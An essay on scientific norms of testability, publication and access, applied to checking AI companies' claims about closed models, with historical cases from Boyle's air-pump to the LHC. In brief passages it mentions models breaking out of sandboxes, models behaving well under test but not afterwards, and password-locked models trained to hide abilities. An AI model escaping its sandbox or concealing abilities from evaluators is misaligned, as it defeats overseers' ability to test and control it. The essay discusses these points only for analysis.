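# Openness norms for verifying AI systems: testability, publication and access to the means of checking

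## What does science ask of someone who makes a claim?

Openness norms are what scientists expect of one another when they announce a result. The claim should be testable, the report should be detailed enough for others to repeat the work, and others should have access to the data, materials or instruments involved. These norms now matter for artificial intelligence because private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models and sell most of them as closed models. Customers of a closed model send requests to the company's service and receive answers, but never get the model itself. The companies publish claims about their models and control nearly all the means of checking those claims.

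In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with the previous model, Fable 5.1, in early testing across three Anthropic products. A request is blocked when a classifier, a program that screens requests, decides it looks like an attempt at hacking or risky biology, and an older model answers instead. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

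To check the 55%, a sceptical reader would need the counts, because a relative figure fits a fall from 20 blocks in every hundred requests to 9 as well as a fall from 2 in every thousand to 0.9. She would also need to know whether both versions received the same requests. Anthropic had recently widened the programmes through which organisations can apply for a less restricted version of the model, and if heavy users of security tools moved over to it, Fable's blocks would fall with no change in the classifiers. If the claim concerns legitimate requests, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) has it, she would need to know who judged them legitimate and by what rule. She can work out for herself that falls of 60% and 40% average 55% only if cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1, assuming that no other kind of block entered the total. For the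 rest she depends on Anthropic's logs. She could send her own set of requests to both versions while both remain on sale and count the blocks, which would be a useful test of how the versions treat those requests but would not check the 55%.

Companies make most claims of this sort in launch announcements and system cards. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and tests. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes training data, refusals of dangerous requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), health advice, invented facts, and whether the model obeys limits and avoids deceiving its users. The company writes the card, chooses most of the tests and can revise the text later. Some cards also include findings from external evaluators, people or organisations outside the company who test its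 models. A card looks like a scientific paper, with methods, figures and tables, but readers have trouble using it as one. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that companies often test different things. Even when companies report the same benchmark (a standard set of test problems), the paper found, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

### Testable, published, within reach

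A claim is testable if some possible observation, open to people other than its author, could show it to be false. It is published if others can read it. A third expectation is that others have access to the means of testing it. A claim can meet any of these expectations while failing another.

Anthropic's 55% is public and testable, since a count of blocks could contradict it, but only Anthropic holds the records containing that count. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as its "most aligned", which Campsie and colleagues cite as an example of an important claim that is not a benchmark claim. The description is public, and paying customers can use the model, but until OpenAI says what it counts as alignment and how it measures it, no particular observation would refute the description. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raised a similar complaint about Anthropic's finding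 that its newest model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. He agreed with the decision but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

Access can also exist without publication. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) recounts that when an earlier model, Fable 5, returned to the market in July 2026, users insisted it had become duller. An outside benchmarking firm worked out in one day that the weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds) were unchanged, and that a classifier was quietly handing the hardest tasks to an older model. On this account, the firm had no company statement to go on and needed only access to the service.

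### Tests that other people can carry out

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known account of testability. He counted a statement as empirical only if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it. He added that a statement is more informative the more it rules out. By that measure, "about 55% fewer blocks" is quite informative. Anthropic's summary of its July 2026 card for another model, Claude Opus 5, used the phrase "high harmless response rates", which is much less informative without a number.

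Popper also saw that tests can disprove a universal claim but cannot prove one. Ten thousand refusals would not prove that a model refuses every request for help with a poison, but one case of compliance that others can reproduce would disprove it. He required that a claim be testable, not that anyone had already tested it.

Who can check a claim matters as much as whether it is logically testable. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, reproduced in Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), Popper argued that objectivity comes from scientists' "friendly-hostile co-operation", not from individual scientists trying to be objective. They criticise one another freely, whatever the author's confidence or standing, and settle disputes by appeal to public experience, meaning experience that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. A researcher's private certainty carries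 no weight in this process, and Popper said this included his own. The same applies to the certainty of a company's safety team, however well founded it may be.

An effect that nobody can repeat has no standing in science. Popper called such effects "occult" and thought no serious physicist would publish a discovery without being able to give instructions for reproducing it. One of his examples was the physicist Dayton Miller, who in the 1920s reported a positive result from the Michelson experiment, a search for the earth's motion through the medium once thought to carry light. Miller had earlier obtained the usual negative result, later tests were also negative, and physicists attributed his finding to an unknown source of error.

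He did allow for things that happen to be gone. If a zoo once had a family of white ravens that has since died, an inquirer can still question witnesses and read documents. Commercial models can also become unavailable. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2 as safe from retirement only until 9 November 2027. Once Anthropic withdraws it, a doubter would have to rely on records, unless the company kept a copy and let her use it.

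Popper admitted that a determined defender can escape any refutation by adjusting a definition or blaming the experiment. An AI company can reply to an unwelcome result that the tester used the wrong version, the wrong settings or a clumsy prompt, and sometimes the company will be right. Popper's answer was that scientists should adopt no procedure that shields a claim from refutation. For a benchmark score, that means publishing the version, settings and scoring method before anybody tries to repeat the test.

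### Getting the same result again

Different scientific fields have used the words "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives definitions meant for every field. Reproducibility is getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is getting consistent results from a new study of the same question, with new data.

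Small details decide whether anyone can reproduce a result. In June 2026 Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with scores on Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated vending business. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that two days later the company corrected the setting for Fable 5's best result from "max effort" to "high effort". Effort is roughly how much reasoning the model does before it answers. An outsider following the original text would have used the wrong setting and might well have concluded that the score was false. Even the right setting doesn't guarantee a match. The National Academies expect reproduced computations to agree almost to the last digit in many cases, but TecAdmin notes that Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to leave out the settings that control randomness in its answers. Someone repeating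 a test on the public service can do little more than compare averages over many runs.

The claim that Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, finds more software flaws than earlier models illustrates replicability. Anthropic tested the model on 1,829 flaws that others had already published, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran its own scans for flaws in Firefox. One of its engineers said the model found roughly twice as many as the previous Mythos had, Help Net Security reports. This is close to a replication, because Mozilla addressed a similar question with new data and got a result in the same direction. However, Mozilla compared the model with a different predecessor and has worked closely with Anthropic all year.

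A study can fail to replicate even if no one made a mistake. The National Academies list undiscovered effects and natural variability among the causes, alongside error, bias and fraud, and they prefer to describe replication as a matter of degree. They also found a surprisingly low rate of computational reproducibility across ordinary published studies, and named proprietary data and code as one added obstacle. Academic practice is therefore an imperfect standard for judging companies.

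### Merton's four norms

Popper explained why tests by others matter. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) asked what makes scientists submit to such tests and described four norms.

The sharing norm, which Merton called "communism", makes findings common property and leaves the discoverer only recognition. This explains the mixed feelings about Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley admired his genius but thought him selfish and anti-social. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever its source. In Merton's example, no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia. Disinterestedness means that the institution rewards honest work and punishes the pursuit of private advantage. Merton thought this norm made fraud rare because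 fellow experts scrutinise scientists' work, not because scientists have finer characters. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence is in, including on matters that a church or a state would rather keep beyond question, such as a totalitarian government's doctrines about race.

Merton's norms are expectations backed by approval and blame. No one had written them down as a code, and Merton inferred them from what scientists did and from their indignation when a colleague broke the rules. In 1914, for instance, ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto supporting their country's war, and scholars on both sides then accused the enemy's science of nationalist bias. Merton argued that the accusation made sense only to people who already accepted universalism.

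The law can permit secrecy that the sharing norm condemns. Merton quoted an 1897 American court decision in a case about the Bell telephone company, under which the inventor of something "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". He thought the norm was incompatible with treating technology as private property. Later sociologists have disputed how far scientists live by his four norms.

Merton's explanation of why the norms hold does not carry over easily to a company. An academic scientist's reward is recognition, which requires publishing. An AI company earns its money from customers, and a full account of its methods would help its rivals. Merton also observed that scientists mostly answer to other experts, whereas physicians and lawyers serve lay clients who can't judge the work. He expected incentives to evade the norms where scientists came to answer mainly to lay people. A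 system card addresses both experts and lay readers. Merton's confidence that fraud was virtually absent from science looks too optimistic beside the National Academies' list of causes, but that rather strengthens his argument for scrutiny by people able to judge the work.

### What a closed model consists of

A claim about a closed model may concern any of its several parts, and the company controls each part differently.

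| Part | What it is | Who holds it | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds | The company | Answers computed with them |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights from particular moments in or after training | The company | Usually the released one only, through the service |
| Training data | The text, images and human feedback that shaped the weights | The company, though some of it is also on the open internet or with partners | A general description |
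| Surrounding software | Classifiers, standing instructions, rules for passing a request to another model | The company | Its effects, mixed with those of the weights |
| Public service | The website and programming interface (API) | The company, with cloud firms that resell access | Use of it, on the company's terms |

With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the weights and run them, although the developer may still keep the training data private.

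The software around a model can change its test results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is available to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. According to paddo, an Anthropic table comparing that earlier pair showed Fable scoring 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. He reports that a footnote attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, though in his view the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A customer who ran the benchmark on Fable and got the lower score would not have refuted any claim about Mythos.

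Companies publish very little about training data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, describes the sources in one sentence as public information from the internet, material obtained through partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. That description would fit many different datasets. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the training data as undisclosed, along with the training methods, the architecture and the number of parameters (weights).

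Checkpoints cause a subtler problem, because a company may let an external evaluator test one version of a model and then release another. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic went on to sell. METR's results are therefore evidence about a model closely related to the product, and customers cannot measure the difference because the public service runs only the released version.

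## Is research that is kept secret still science?

A company's staff can run careful experiments on a model, write them up and show them to nobody outside. Bright and Heesen (2023) argue in *To be Scientific is to be Communist* that such work isn't science, however good it is. "Communist" is Merton's word for the norm of sharing research, which in their view separates science from other kinds of inquiry. Their main example is the drug industry.

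Bright and Heesen define science by how researchers treat one another. On their account, a claim is scientific if its authors make it available to the scientific community and don't assert property rights that keep other researchers from reaching, using or evaluating it. A claim can meet this standard to a greater or lesser degree. They reject the simpler view that "scientific" just means reliable, because reliability doesn't distinguish science from other knowledge. A study that looks for an effect and fails to find one is still scientific, and Newton's physics is still science although physicists now have a better theory. Someone who correctly notes the colour of the chairs in a room has knowledge that nobody would call scientific.

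By this standard, alchemists who kept secret journals were not scientists. Neither are cranks, who share their work eagerly but dismiss all criticism because they don't accept that anyone else has a right to judge it. Historians and literary scholars do count as scientists, which sounds less odd in German, where *Wissenschaft* includes the humanities. Bright and Heesen also cite surveys of what scientists think their colleagues should do. In one, more than 75% of respondents supported each of Merton's norms, and no more than about 25% supported the opposite principles. In other surveys, support for sharing was as high as 95%.

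Companies have reasons to withhold research that universities mostly lack. They may want to keep a lead over a rival, protect a manufacturing process or avoid bad publicity, and they can drop research that seems to be heading towards an unwelcome answer. Bright and Heesen think the pressure to publish tempts academics to massage their statistics. But the same pressure makes academics share their work, whereas companies share only when it suits the business.

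Whether research at an AI company counts as science would depend on the claim, not the employer. A paper with code and data that anyone can use would be as scientific as one from a university. A system card would be partly scientific, since it is public but much of the evidence behind it is not. An unpublished safety test would not count as science. Bright and Heesen conclude that companies should have to share more. They reply to the worry that companies would then do less research by saying that a state could nationalise both the research and the companies. A reader can accept their diagnosis without this remedy, but a large amount of research is at issue. Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science* cites a 2022 estimate that American businesses spent $485 billion on research and development, nearly three-quarters of the national total. Industry researchers can use academic findings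 freely, while academics typically can't use industry's.

Bright and Heesen admit that they have no conclusive argument, and that they chose sharing as the test partly because it lets them criticise commercial research. A company scientist could fairly reply that they chose that test to exclude her.

### "If it's not published"

AI researchers had a rougher version of this dispute publicly in May 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk and Yann LeCun's social media feud highlights key differences*, it began when Elon Musk advertised jobs at his AI company xAI and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied with a list of reasons not to work for him. Musk asked what "science" LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk told him to try harder.

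LeCun then told another user that unpublished work is "definitely not science". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief* reports that Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said. LeCun explained that to count as science, research has to be correct and reproducible, and a publication has to describe it in enough detail. He added that people who turn unpublished research into a product might die rich but would be "a bit bitter and largely forgotten". After more objections he took a weaker position, which The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk's Latest Dust-Up* (2024) also records. He said that science advances when people verify, reproduce and improve on one another's ideas, so research that nobody publishes in some way will probably have no impact.

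Within a few days, LeCun offered a definition of science, a remark about fame and a prediction about influence. The prediction is the easiest to defend, but only if "impact" means impact on other researchers, because a secret technique in a product with millions of users has a large impact of another kind.

The replies were divided. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, praised scientists who publish despite earning less money and recognition than entrepreneurs. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, complained of "extreme arrogance and elitism". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought LeCun's definition narrow-minded. In *Elon Musk 1, Yann LeCun 1, Humanity*, he added that publishing a paper is not necessarily progress, and said he couldn't offhand think of an important recent paper by LeCun that others had independently validated.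 Marcus was taking a jab at LeCun, but he identified a gap in LeCun's slogan, since a published result may be one that nobody has checked. LeCun was still arguing a week later, when Shibu (2024), in *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*, reported his posts under a headline that included the words "Secrecy Hampers Progress".

### Secret findings that held up

Secret laboratories have made real discoveries. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised a way for people to exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed essentially the same method at MIT and published it in 1977. GCHQ didn't reveal Cocks's work until 1997. IBM's designers in the 1970s also knew of a powerful technique for breaking ciphers. They built the American government's standard cipher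 to resist it, and kept the technique secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Academic cryptographers rediscovered it around 1990 and found that the cipher resisted it surprisingly well.

These cases show that unpublished work can be sound. They aren't evidence of how often it is sound, because an agency has little reason to reveal secret results that turned out to be wrong. Because the work was secret, other people had to make both discoveries a second time.

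Even open science involves a good deal of secrecy. Ian Mitroff (1974) studied scientists who worked on the Apollo moon programme and found that they followed "counter-norms" as well as Merton's norms. They kept findings to themselves, judged results by the reputation of the people who produced them, pursued their own interests and clung to their own theories. The later survey figures are consistent with his findings, because people can disapprove of secrecy and still practise it. But a moon scientist who hid a new result usually did so to publish it first, whereas a company may never publish.

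The philosopher David Resnik takes a more moderate position than Bright and Heesen. He treats openness as a duty that other duties can outweigh, such as protecting national security or the privacy of research subjects, and he accepts that researchers may have good reason to protect credit and intellectual property. On this view, whoever withholds something ought to be able to name the competing reason, and the reason ought to fit what they withhold. An AI company that withholds a model's instructions for making a pathogen has an obvious reason. That reason would not justify withholding the number of requests its classifiers blocked last month, so the company would need to give another, perhaps that rivals could learn about its customers from the figures.

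### Why self-interested scientists share

In Merton's account, scientists are rewarded with recognition. Under the priority rule, all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, which gives scientists a reason to publish quickly and also a reason to keep their work secret until they do. When Galileo saw Saturn as a "triple star" in 1610 (he was seeing its rings), he announced it in an anagram, which established that he was first without helping his rivals.

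Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, thinks the priority rule strongly discourages competing groups from sharing information, although sharing benefits society because someone reaches the goal sooner. His solution is a contract to share. In his mathematical models, if rival groups pool what they know and the information speeds them all up equally, each becomes more likely to reach the goal, while its chance of winning a race that its rivals could also finish stays the same. Every group therefore gains from the contract, though each would still be tempted to withhold its own results while the others shared theirs. The argument fails when the information helps one group more than another, because the group that would lose its lead has reason to keep its results secret.

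Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists don't need a contract to make them share their work. Many large discoveries break into smaller ones, and a scientist who publishes a smaller one gets credit for it at once. Publishing can still backfire. Heesen mentions that Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory behind the laser and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

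A small example, with invented numbers, shows how the two considerations trade off. Laboratories A and B are equally fast and are racing through a project of two steps, each worth one unit of credit. A has just finished step one and B has not. If A publishes, it gets one unit, B can start on step two immediately, and each has an even chance of finishing it first. A can expect

1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 units.

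If A hides its result, it has an even chance of finishing step two before B finishes step one, in which case it collects both units. Otherwise B finishes step one and publishes it, taking that credit, and A has an even chance at step two. A can expect

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units.

So A should publish. (B would also choose to publish on finishing step one, since that brings it 1.5 units, while hiding gives it only an even chance of both units, worth 1.)

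Suppose there is a commercial premium, V, for finishing the whole project while B still lacks step one, such as the profit from some months as the only seller. A can't earn it after publishing, because B then has step one. Hiding is now worth 1.25 + 0.5V, which exceeds the 1.5 from publishing once V is more than 0.5, or half the credit for a single step.

Secrecy can also be A's better option without any premium, if A doesn't care much about credit for step one. If that credit is worth *c* and step two is still worth one unit, publishing is worth *c* + 0.5 and hiding is worth 0.5*c* + 0.75, so hiding is better whenever *c* is below one half. A university laboratory depends on this kind of credit. For a company that sells models, *c* may be small and V large, and both favour secrecy.

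Heesen proves that, for any number of scientists and steps, scientists who care only about credit will publish every step as they finish it if the credit for each step is proportional to its difficulty, or if earlier steps earn more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones. They may not if too much of the credit comes at the end. In one of his examples, two equally fast scientists work on two steps that earn 16 units of credit each, but the second step takes only a third as long as the first. If both share the first step, each can expect 16 units. If only one hides it, she can expect 17 and the other 15. Both therefore hide it, and each can expect 16, the same as if both had shared.

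Heesen's explanation covers only results big enough to publish. Strevens objects that it leaves out raw data and details of method, which scientists have much less reason to share. Heesen replies that scientists do share these far less, and suggests giving them credit when they do. But such data and details are often the most useful part for anyone trying to check a claim.

Some findings hardly affect a commercial race. A better way of testing models for dangerous behaviour may give rivals little to sell, so a company would lose little by publishing it. A test result showing that the company's own model misbehaves may be just as useless to rivals, but publishing it could drive away customers, and neither Strevens nor Heesen includes that loss in his model. Companies are therefore likely to be more willing to publish their safety-testing methods than their unflattering results.

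### What "not science" means for a safety claim

The claim that a company's secret research is "not science" could mean that its findings aren't true, that its researchers deserve no credit for them, or that outsiders don't yet have good reason to believe them.

Secrecy doesn't make a finding false. Cocks's method worked just as well before it was made public in 1997 as after. Bright and Heesen likewise say that sharing a particular piece of work guarantees nothing about its quality, and that the value of sharing lies in what the whole community gains when everyone does it. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a safety test as wrong because it is unpublished.

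Credit matters a great deal to academics. According to the essay *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, a scientist earns it by disclosing the finding, with all of the data, on a definite date. Other scientists must then accept the finding, which can take years, and promotions and grants follow from that acceptance. A company whose customers pay anyway can do without these rewards, so refusing it credit puts little pressure on it to disclose its findings. Customers and regulators also care little about who first discovered that a safeguard works.

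For a safety claim, the important question is whether people should believe it. When Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on the previous model, it wants customers and governments to rely on that. Its own staff may be entitled to believe it, because they have seen the tests. Everyone else has only the company's word, which is some evidence, since a company caught in a falsehood would suffer for it. But the company has an interest in the answer and decides which results to release. Bright and Heesen cite evidence that tobacco and drug companies, among others, have used selective release to mislead the public for years. Readers can discount what AI companies say about themselves without assuming that these companies do the same.

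Outsiders can gain better reason to believe a claim without full publication. Suppose an evaluator sees the tests under a confidentiality agreement and reports that they support the claim. If readers know what she saw and that she was free to report bad news, they have more reason to believe the claim, although the scientific community still can't examine the evidence. Such an arrangement counts for little under Bright and Heesen's standard, which is a weakness of the standard if the aim is to decide whom to believe. Publishing a claim without giving anyone the means of checking it helps readers less, even though more people see it.

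Some researchers think that safety claims need stricter standards than other claims about AI. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives two reasons. First, most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that a system won't do something, even when people push it to. Second, most AI research reports average performance, while safety depends on the worst cases. Navaie argues that a score of 99.9% on a safety test is less informative than the 0.1% of cases in which the model failed. A model might also behave well during a test and badly afterwards, so a pass is still open to doubt.

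Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification. The code has a four-level "disclosure ladder", meant to reconcile openness with commercial confidentiality and with the danger of publishing information that people could misuse. Its purpose is to let independent reviewers inspect and contest the evidence behind a safety claim. Navaie doesn't claim that following the code would prove a system safe.

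In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine included a substantive discussion of their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but a larger study with a second coder is under way. The pilot suggests that alignment researchers usually publish before anyone outside has checked their work. It can't show how often others check it later, because a paper can't cite a replication done after it appears.

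Navaie expects laboratories to hesitate to adopt the code, because one that adopts it alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. Strevens's groups face much the same problem when each would gain from an agreement to share but none wants to go first.

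## How do scientists check results from an instrument few people can use?

A published result is hard to check if repeating it requires a rare machine. Robert Boyle had this problem in 1660, when he described forty-three experiments with an air-pump. Robert Hooke and an instrument maker had built the pump for him. It drew the air out of a large glass globe so that Boyle could see how things behaved in its absence. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, the historians Shapin and Schaffer could trace only about seven such pumps working at any one time in the 1660s, in England, Holland and France. The pumps were expensive and leaked constantly. Boyle, a son of the Earl of Cork, could afford one, but other wealthy natural philosophers balked at the cost.

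Few readers could repeat Boyle's experiments, so he used witnesses to vouch for the results. *Seeing and Believing*, the second chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's 1985 book, describes how he performed experiments before groups of learned men and, for the important experiments, named those present and gave their qualifications. He compared this to a murder trial, in which the testimony of two witnesses can be enough to convict although neither would be enough alone. Hooke drew up a rule that people who watched an experiment at the Royal Society, the new scientific body in London, should sign the record of it.

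Boyle wrote reports detailed enough for people who couldn't attend his experiments to picture them, a practice Shapin and Schaffer call "virtual witnessing". He also reported his failures. He once lowered two marble discs, stuck together face to face, into the globe and expected them to drop apart as the air left, but they held, and he blamed a leak.

Witnesses could vouch for what the discs did. They couldn't see how much air remained in the globe, and Boyle's explanation depended on that.

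### A room with a master

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked this arrangement in a dialogue of August 1661. He asks why only about fifty men meet to watch the experiments, and whether anyone who wishes can come and give an opinion. His imaginary experimenter admits that the meeting place is not public. Hobbes replies that the master of the place could admit a hundred men instead of fifty if he pleased. Hobbes was well informed, since the Royal Society had recently decided to limit itself to fifty-five members, plus anyone of the rank of baron or above.

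Hobbes also argued that the pump could not work as Boyle claimed. Air would slip between the leather washer and the brass cylinder, he said, and the force of pumping would stretch the cylinder and let in more. Boyle and the Royal Society never admitted him to their discussions, but over the next two years they rebuilt their pumps at the points he had criticised. Hobbes had identified those points without even a picture of the machine, so a written description can be enough for a critic to find a fault in a design. He did not want to join their discussions, though, because he thought experiments could never give philosophy the certainty it needed, however many people watched.

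### Dutch water that would not fall

A more serious challenge came from Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch natural philosopher and friend of the Society, who saw the pump discussed and demonstrated in London in April 1661 and built his own that autumn. In one of Boyle's experiments, a tube of water stood upside down in a dish inside the globe. The water in the tube fell as Boyle pumped, and his explanation was that air pressing on the dish had been holding it up. Huygens repeated this in December and the water fell for him too. But when he first removed the dissolved air from the water, it stayed up however long he pumped.

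Huygens took this as proof that his pump was better than Boyle's, and as a sign that some fluid subtler than ordinary air was at work. Boyle took it as proof that Huygens's pump still had air in it, and advised him to put a gauge in the globe. Huygens answered that he had done the experiment more than thirty times. Nobody in London could repeat it, partly because the Society's pump was often out of order, and Robert Moray, who carried the letters between Huygens and Boyle, wondered whether Dutch water was different.

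The dispute lasted about eighteen months. In the summer of 1663 Huygens came to London and worked on the Society's pump with Hooke. Their first attempt failed, but within about a week the water stayed up, and the English accepted that the effect was real. Boyle saw it for himself later that summer but still suspected that enough air remained in the globe to support three or four feet of water.

He was probably right. The physicist Nauenberg, in *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens' "Anomalous Suspension"*, repeated both versions with a modern pump and a shorter tube. He concluded that in Boyle's version, air bubbled out of the water, collected at the top of the tube and pushed the water down. Huygens had removed that air, so his four feet of water would fall only if the pressure in the globe dropped below about 15% of normal. Nauenberg thinks the early pumps couldn't achieve this,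 though Huygens believed he had removed 99% of the air. Huygens's visit to London settled whether the effect occurred but not what caused it. A good gauge would have helped more with finding the cause than another distinguished witness.

### What a written account leaves out

No one in the 1660s built Boyle's kind of pump from his text alone. Otto von Guericke, whose earlier German pump had inspired Boyle's, and the experimental academy in Florence both had full descriptions of Boyle's pump, but neither built one. Those who succeeded had seen a pump working or had help from someone who had.

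Three centuries later, the sociologist Harry Collins found much the same thing when he studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. They learned through visits and telephone calls, or by taking on someone who already knew how. One group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

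In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained one cause of such failures. The laser fired only if the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode was short. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Early builders didn't know that the wire's length mattered, so they could hardly have mentioned it in their articles. Collins calls such know-how tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist Michael Polanyi for skills that people have but can't fully put into words.

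Written instructions could also mislead. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

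Some of the trouble was deliberate. A member of the original Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Someone who can't get the laser to work can't easily tell whether she is missing something others held back or something they don't realize they know. A rule requiring fuller disclosure would help with the first problem, but only contact with those scientists helps with the second.

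Collins added in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody built the laser with help from a "middle man" who had not built one himself. Western physicists did not manage to repeat a Russian measurement of how little energy vibrating sapphire loses until 1999, about twenty years after the original. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

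### The experimenter's regress

Everyone could agree on whether a laser was working, but Collins's other main case had no agreed test. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Collins (1975) argued in *The Seven Sexes* that a scientist in Weber's position can always reply that the others did the experiment badly. The only sure sign of a good detector is that it gives the right result, but the physicists disagreed about whether there were any waves to detect. Collins later named this circle the experimenter's regress. Boyle and Huygens had faced the same problem, since each judged the other's pump by whether the water fell.

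The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin objects that calibration usually breaks the circle. Physicists feed an instrument a known signal that resembles the one they are looking for and see whether it responds. Weber's critics did this with small electrical pulses, which their detectors picked up better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin argues that this dispute makes the gravitational-wave case unusual, because in most experiments the stand-in signal is clearly adequate. He adds that the critics had other reasons for doubt, including a programming error by Weber and his report of matching signals from two detectors whose records turned out to come from times about four hours apart.

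Collins replied that he had never called the critics irrational or said that replication is impossible. His claim is narrower than the word "regress" suggests, but still important. It is that repeating the experiment will not settle the argument by itself when people don't agree on a stand-in.

Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities often have this problem. If an external evaluator fails to get a model to plan a cyberattack, perhaps the model can't do it, or perhaps the evaluator wasn't skilled enough to bring the ability out. One way to calibrate such tests is to try them on a model known to have a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the request contained a password, then checked whether standard methods could recover it without the password. If an evaluator's method fails on such a model, the evaluator learns that the method can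 miss hidden abilities. If it succeeds, a critic can still object, as Weber did, that the stand-in may not resemble the real thing.

### Two detectors at one collider

*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) applies the debate between Collins and Franklin to the largest scientific instrument in the world. The collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, smashes protons together at energies no other machine can reach. No other laboratory can repeat its results, so physicists built two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the ring to repeat each other's measurements. The detectors differ in design (ATLAS measures the energy of light particles in liquid argon, CMS in crystals), and separate teams of about 3,000 scientists run them and analyse the data.

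In December 2015 both teams reported slightly more pairs of photons, or particles of light, than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. That is six times the mass of the Higgs boson, and no known particle would produce such an excess. ATLAS calculated that chance alone would produce so large an excess at that mass about once in 6,000 tries. But the team had searched a wide range of masses, and a chance excess could have appeared at any of them. Allowing for this, the odds were about 1 in 45 for ATLAS and about 1 in 9 for CMS. Particle physicists require odds of about 1 in 3.5 million before they announce a discovery, and neither team announced one.

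Theorists were less restrained, and wrote some 500 papers about what the new particle might be within eight months of two independent teams reporting a bump in the same place. In August 2016 both teams reported that the bump was absent from a new dataset about four times as large.

A second detector is very good at exposing a fault in the first, because a badly calibrated crystal in CMS has no effect on ATLAS. It offers less protection against a chance result in a small sample, and the agreement between the two teams made the evidence for the bump look stronger than it was. The same teams corrected this by collecting more data, which they published even though it ended the excitement about the bump.

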